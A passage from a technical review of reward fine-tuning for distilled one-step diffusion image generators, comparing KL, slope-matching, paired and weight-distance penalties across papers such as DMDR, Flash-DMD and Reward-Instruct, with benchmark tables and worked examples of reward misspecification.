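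They also attribute the improvement to the KL divergence's tendency to settle on a few modes. The formulas give this explanation little support. For the earlier target with two equal clusters at −5 and 5, a generator that covers only the cluster at 5 has a KL divergence of 0.69. The average squared difference between the slopes is only about 0.00002, however, because the slope inside one cluster hardly depends on whether the other exists. At t = 5 the clusters overlap, and the difference rises to about 0.017, so the slope penalty can detect a missing mode only at high noise levels.

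The experimental evidence is better. Both methods in the table fine-tune DMD2, a one-step generator distilled from Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), with PickScore as the target reward. The table shows PickScore multiplied by 100. The first three scores use prompts from Parti-Prompts, and FID uses captions from COCO, a dataset of photographs.

| Training | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
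| DMD2, untuned | 22.49 | 0.93 | 32.97 | 15.80 |
| KL, no reward | 22.53 | 1.06 | 33.02 | 21.62 |
| KL, with reward | 22.60 | 1.06 | 32.94 | 21.42 |
| Slopes, no reward | 22.73 | 1.05 | 32.93 | 18.84 |
| Slopes, with reward | 23.04 | 1.07 | 32.82 | 19.09 |
| Slopes, with reward, longer training | 23.31 | 1.14 | 32.75 | 21.15 |

The reward raised PickScore by 0.31 points with the slope penalty and by 0.07 with the KL penalty. Both runs gave the reward a weight of 100, but the penalties have different scales, so they may not have restrained the generator equally. The slope penalty's lower FID is some evidence that it wasn't simply weaker. After longer training, the run with the slope penalty had about the same FID as the KL run and a higher PickScore. The claim that the slope penalty preserves diversity is based on example pictures.

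### Distilling and tuning at the same time

The choice of reference is the subject of Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution Matching Distillation Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a different group from the one behind DrPO. Distribution Matching Distillation (DMD) trains a fast generator by minimising the integral KL divergence from a multi-step teacher. Their method, DMDR, adds a reward while distillation continues:

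L = L_DMD + λL_reward.

With a differentiable reward, this has the same form as the Diff-Instruct++ objective. They argue that distillation loses some of the teacher's modes, so the distilled generator is a poor reference, and tuning against it after distillation overfits to the reward. They therefore recommend running reward tuning and distillation together, with the multi-step teacher as the reference.

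The paper's measurements support the claim that distillation loses variety. With Stable Diffusion 3 Medium as the teacher, the average perceptual distance between pictures (LPIPS) fell from 0.684 to 0.566 after DMD. Tilting the distilled generator's distribution toward a reward cannot restore modes it has lost, so the generator is a poor reference for anyone who wants those modes back.

It is less clear that a poor reference causes overfitting. A KL penalty toward a generator with little variety strongly penalizes every picture outside that generator's range, including strange pictures with high rewards. It would keep variety low, but it could still reduce reward hacking.

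The main experiment introduced HPSv2.1 as a reward after 1,000 iterations of distillation. Tuning without further distillation gave the highest reward on the training prompts, but the test reward levelled off and the score on DPG-Bench, a test of prompt following, collapsed. Training on distillation and the reward together improved both the test reward and the DPG-Bench score. These results appear only as curves. The main text mentions no penalty for moving away from a reference in the run without distillation. If that run had none, the experiment compares having a reference with having none, and cannot show which reference is better. A fairer control would use the same integral KL divergence to keep the generator close to a frozen copy of the distilled generator.

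The numerical comparison with sequential training uses PSO, applied to DMD2 after distillation from SDXL:

| Training | Steps | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | Aesthetic score | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMD2 | 4 | 28.57 | 22.15 | 5.70 | 34.52 |
| DMD2, then PSO | 4 | 29.87 | 22.26 | 5.80 | 34.01 |
| DMDR | 4 | 32.98 | 22.71 | 6.03 | 35.49 |
| DMD2 | 1 | 26.60 | 21.73 | 5.62 | 34.30 |
| DMDR | 1 | 32.01 | 22.85 | 6.12 | 35.62 |

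DMDR scores higher than sequential training on all four measures. It trained on HPSv2.1 and a CLIP-based reward, so PickScore and the aesthetic score are the better checks, and its margins are smaller on those two. PSO also differs from DMDR in its update rule, so joint training may not explain the whole gap. The one-step rows contain no sequential baseline.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues also tried the reverse order, tuning the multi-step model before distilling it. This scored 30.42 on HPSv2.1, compared with 31.42 for joint training, and the two were nearly equal on DPG-Bench (85.92 and 86.08). Joint training also generated its training images about ten times as fast, because each image needed only a few steps.

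Diff-Instruct∗ starts from a finished DMD2 generator and keeps it close to its teacher, the multi-step SDXL model. A developer can therefore still use the teacher as the reference after distillation has ended.

Using the teacher as the reference did not bring back the lost variety:

| Model based on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | HPSv2.1 | LPIPS diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step teacher | 28.40 | 0.684 |
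| Teacher tuned with the reward gradient | 32.07 | 0.560 |
| DMD | 28.02 | 0.566 |
| DMD, then PSO | 30.12 | 0.554 |
| DMDR, λ = 0.1 | 30.40 | 0.560 |
| DMDR, λ = 0.5 | 32.11 | 0.555 |
| DMDR, λ = 1 | 32.48 | 0.527 |

At λ = 0.5, DMDR is about as diverse as the sequential version and has a higher reward. Most of the loss of diversity relative to the teacher was already present after DMD. Jiang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty can't eliminate this loss, and offer λ as a way to trade diversity against reward.

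They also trained one-step generators on ImageNet, with a reward for pictures that a classifier recognises. The reward cut recall from 0.64 to 0.40 and raised FID from 2.13 to 6.95. Without any reward, a change to the teacher did even more damage. Classifier-free guidance, a common technique that exaggerates the prompt's influence, replaces the teacher's slope with

s(x_t) + ω[s(x_t | c) − s(x_t)].

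Distilling with ω = 4 reduced recall to 0.11. Luo's explanation is that, at each noise level, guidance acts like a reward for images that are more probable with the prompt than without it. The guided teacher is therefore a reference already tilted toward that reward, and staying close to it can itself reduce variety.

### Using the penalties without a reward gradient

Diff-Instruct++ and Diff-Instruct∗ both backpropagate through the reward, but their penalties don't depend on the reward. The reward adds a separate term to the update, so a direction from another source could replace ∇r. TDM-R1 already does this for a four-step generator, combining a surrogate trained on reward values with a term that pulls the generator toward a teacher.

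DMDR raised its four-step generator's HPSv2.1 score from 28.84 to 32.11 with the reward gradient and to 31.45 with GRPO, which uses only reward values. GRPO achieved about 80% of the gain with nearly the same DPG-Bench score (85.08 against 85.30). With one step, GRPO would again lack the random choices it needs. DrPO's preference field could provide the update direction instead, since its gradient and the penalty's gradient both update the same generator weights. None of these papers tests that combination. It would require a teacher and an auxiliary diffusion model, and developers would have to balance DrPO's fixed-size push against the penalty.

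In its first stage, DMDR uses the reward's value but not its gradient. It multiplies each picture's distillation push by exp(r/b), where r is the picture's reward and b is the highest reward in the batch. Jiang, Liu and colleagues describe this as distilling toward a reward-tilted teacher, but the end point of their printed update is the ordinary teacher. Once the generator matches that teacher, the slopes agree and the push is zero for every picture, so the weights matter only while the match is imperfect. The weights also differ little within a batch. If rewards range from 28 to 32, the best picture gets only 1.13 times the weight of the worst. In their experiment, this weighting sped up early gains in reward, which then levelled off.

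### How much distillation to keep

In Flash-DMD, Chen and colleagues alternate between reward updates and distillation updates instead of adding the losses. For a reward update, the four-step generator makes four different continuations of one noisy latent. A reward model that accepts noisy latents picks the best and the worst, and a DPO loss makes the best one more probable. This loss depends on the probability of a random sampling step, so it does not carry over to one-step generators, although alternating the updates could.

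They varied the number of reward updates per distillation update, keeping the total at 2,000 iterations. The table multiplies all scores by 100.

| Reward updates per distillation update | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 23.22 | 29.60 | 32.92 |
| 1 | 23.30 | 29.45 | 32.84 |
| 2 | 23.29 | 29.42 | 32.71 |
| 5 | 23.45 | 29.04 | 32.75 |
| 10 | 23.44 | 28.74 | 32.72 |
| Reward updates only | 23.45 | 28.82 | 32.84 |

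HPSv2 fell less when distillation was more frequent, which suggests that distillation restrains the generator, but the benefit is modest. Compared with reward-only tuning, five reward updates per distillation update gave the same PickScore, an HPSv2 score 0.22 points higher and a CLIP similarity 0.09 lower. The final Flash-DMD model did better, but it trained for longer and with an added adversarial loss.

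Luo, Hu and colleagues conclude that tuning can do without distillation losses. In their reimplementation of Diff-Instruct++, the reward's gradient was much larger than the penalty's throughout training, and the generator collapsed when they used HPSv2.1 as the reward. They regard the penalty as an expensive form of regularisation. Their alternative, Reward-Instruct (R0 in the paper's first version), trains a four-step generator on reward gradients and adds the penalty

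‖W_θ − W_ref‖²,

the squared distance between the generator's weights and those of the pretrained diffusion model. It also varies the amount of fresh noise between steps and combines several rewards after scaling their gradients to equal length.

At the optimum of a penalised objective, the average gradients of the reward and the penalty with respect to the weights cancel. A reward gradient that dominates throughout training therefore suggests that the penalty was too weak in that run, or that training stopped far from the optimum. The gradient measurement does not show that a stronger distillation penalty would fail.

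Reward-Instruct also keeps the generator close to a reference, but it measures the distance between their weights. This needs no auxiliary network, but it is a crude guide to how much the pictures change, because some weights can change a lot with little effect while small changes to others may ruin the output. The method also uses random noise between steps, which would not help a one-step generator because it has no intermediate steps. Luo, Hu and colleagues argue that a lack of randomness is not necessarily a problem when prompts are very specific, but some developers may want several different pictures per prompt.

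### Anchoring each picture or the whole distribution

A paired penalty is cheaper than either divergence. It compares the pictures that the tuned and reference generators make from the same noise:

P = E‖G_θ(z) − G_ref(z)‖².

A small P means the two distributions are close, because pairing pictures by their noise is one way of transporting one distribution to the other. But P can be large even when the distributions are identical. If G_ref(z) = z and G_θ(z) = −z, both generators produce the same Gaussian, so a distributional penalty is correctly zero, but P = 4.

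The paired penalty therefore penalizes some changes that the tilted target requires. In the example with dog photographs, drawings and oil paintings, the target at β = 3 reduces photographs from 90% to 13%, so most noise vectors that gave a photograph must give something else. Suppose the squared distance between any two kinds is A and the penalty has weight λ. Turning a photograph into an oil painting gains 2 points of reward, turning a drawing into one gains 1, and either change adds λA to the penalty. If λA is below 1, every photograph and drawing turns into an oil painting. Between 1 and 2, the photographs change and the drawings stay. Above 2, nothing changes. The shares jump at these thresholds, and no value of λ gives the mixture in the tilted distribution.

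The paired penalty has an advantage over a distributional penalty against mode collapse. If a generator returns the same picture for every noise vector, the paired penalty pulls each output toward a different reference picture, which restores variety. A distributional penalty gives the identical outputs the same average push, so it may not separate them. It can oppose a collapse in progress but is less suited to reversing a complete one.

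The paired penalty is less effective against small but unusual changes. Suppose that adding a faint texture raises the reward and moves a picture by 0.1, in a direction where pictures from the reference vary by only 0.01. The paired penalty is 0.01, the same as for a harmless shift of equal size. The KL divergence without noise is 50, because the reference almost never produces such a texture. At t = 1 it is only 0.005, so the KL divergence penalises the texture strongly only at low noise levels. Computing the paired distance in the features of an image encoder may help, if the texture changes those features.

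The paired and distributional penalties can work together. The original DMD added a regression loss to its distributional loss, and DMD2 replaced the regression loss with an adversarial one. In reward tuning, a lightly weighted paired penalty could guard against collapse while a distributional penalty keeps textures realistic, but using both adds a second weight to tune.

### Why closeness cannot correct a wrong reward

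These penalties apply the same way whether a high reward comes from quality or from the scorer's error. A KL penalty does limit the error, though. If the error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_e under the reference, a generator at divergence K can raise the average error by at most σ_e√(2K). With σ_e = 0.5, that is half a point at K = 0.5 and one point at K = 2. But if true quality is also normally distributed, with standard deviation σ_q, its average can rise by at most σ_q√(2K), so tightening the penalty lowers both limits.

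The best strength therefore depends on how the reward is wrong. Let x measure colour saturation, with mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference, and let the reward be r = x. Suppose people's actual preference is q = x − x²/4, so that a little extra saturation helps and a lot hurts. Tilting moves the mean of x to β, and the average quality becomes

E[q] = β − (β² + 1)/4.

Quality rises from −0.25 at β = 0 to 0.75 at β = 2, then falls to −0.25 at β = 4 and −3.25 at β = 6, although the reward rises throughout. If people instead disliked any added saturation, with q = −x, every positive β would make the pictures worse, and the only adequate penalty would be one that prevents the reward from having any effect.

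Developers can't find the turning point from the reward, so they have to compare several strengths on held-out scores. When Jiang, Liu and colleagues raised λ from 1 to 2, the target score HPSv2.1 hardly changed, from 32.90 to 32.77, but DPG-Bench fell from 85.04 to 82.48 and PickScore from 22.47 to 22.11.
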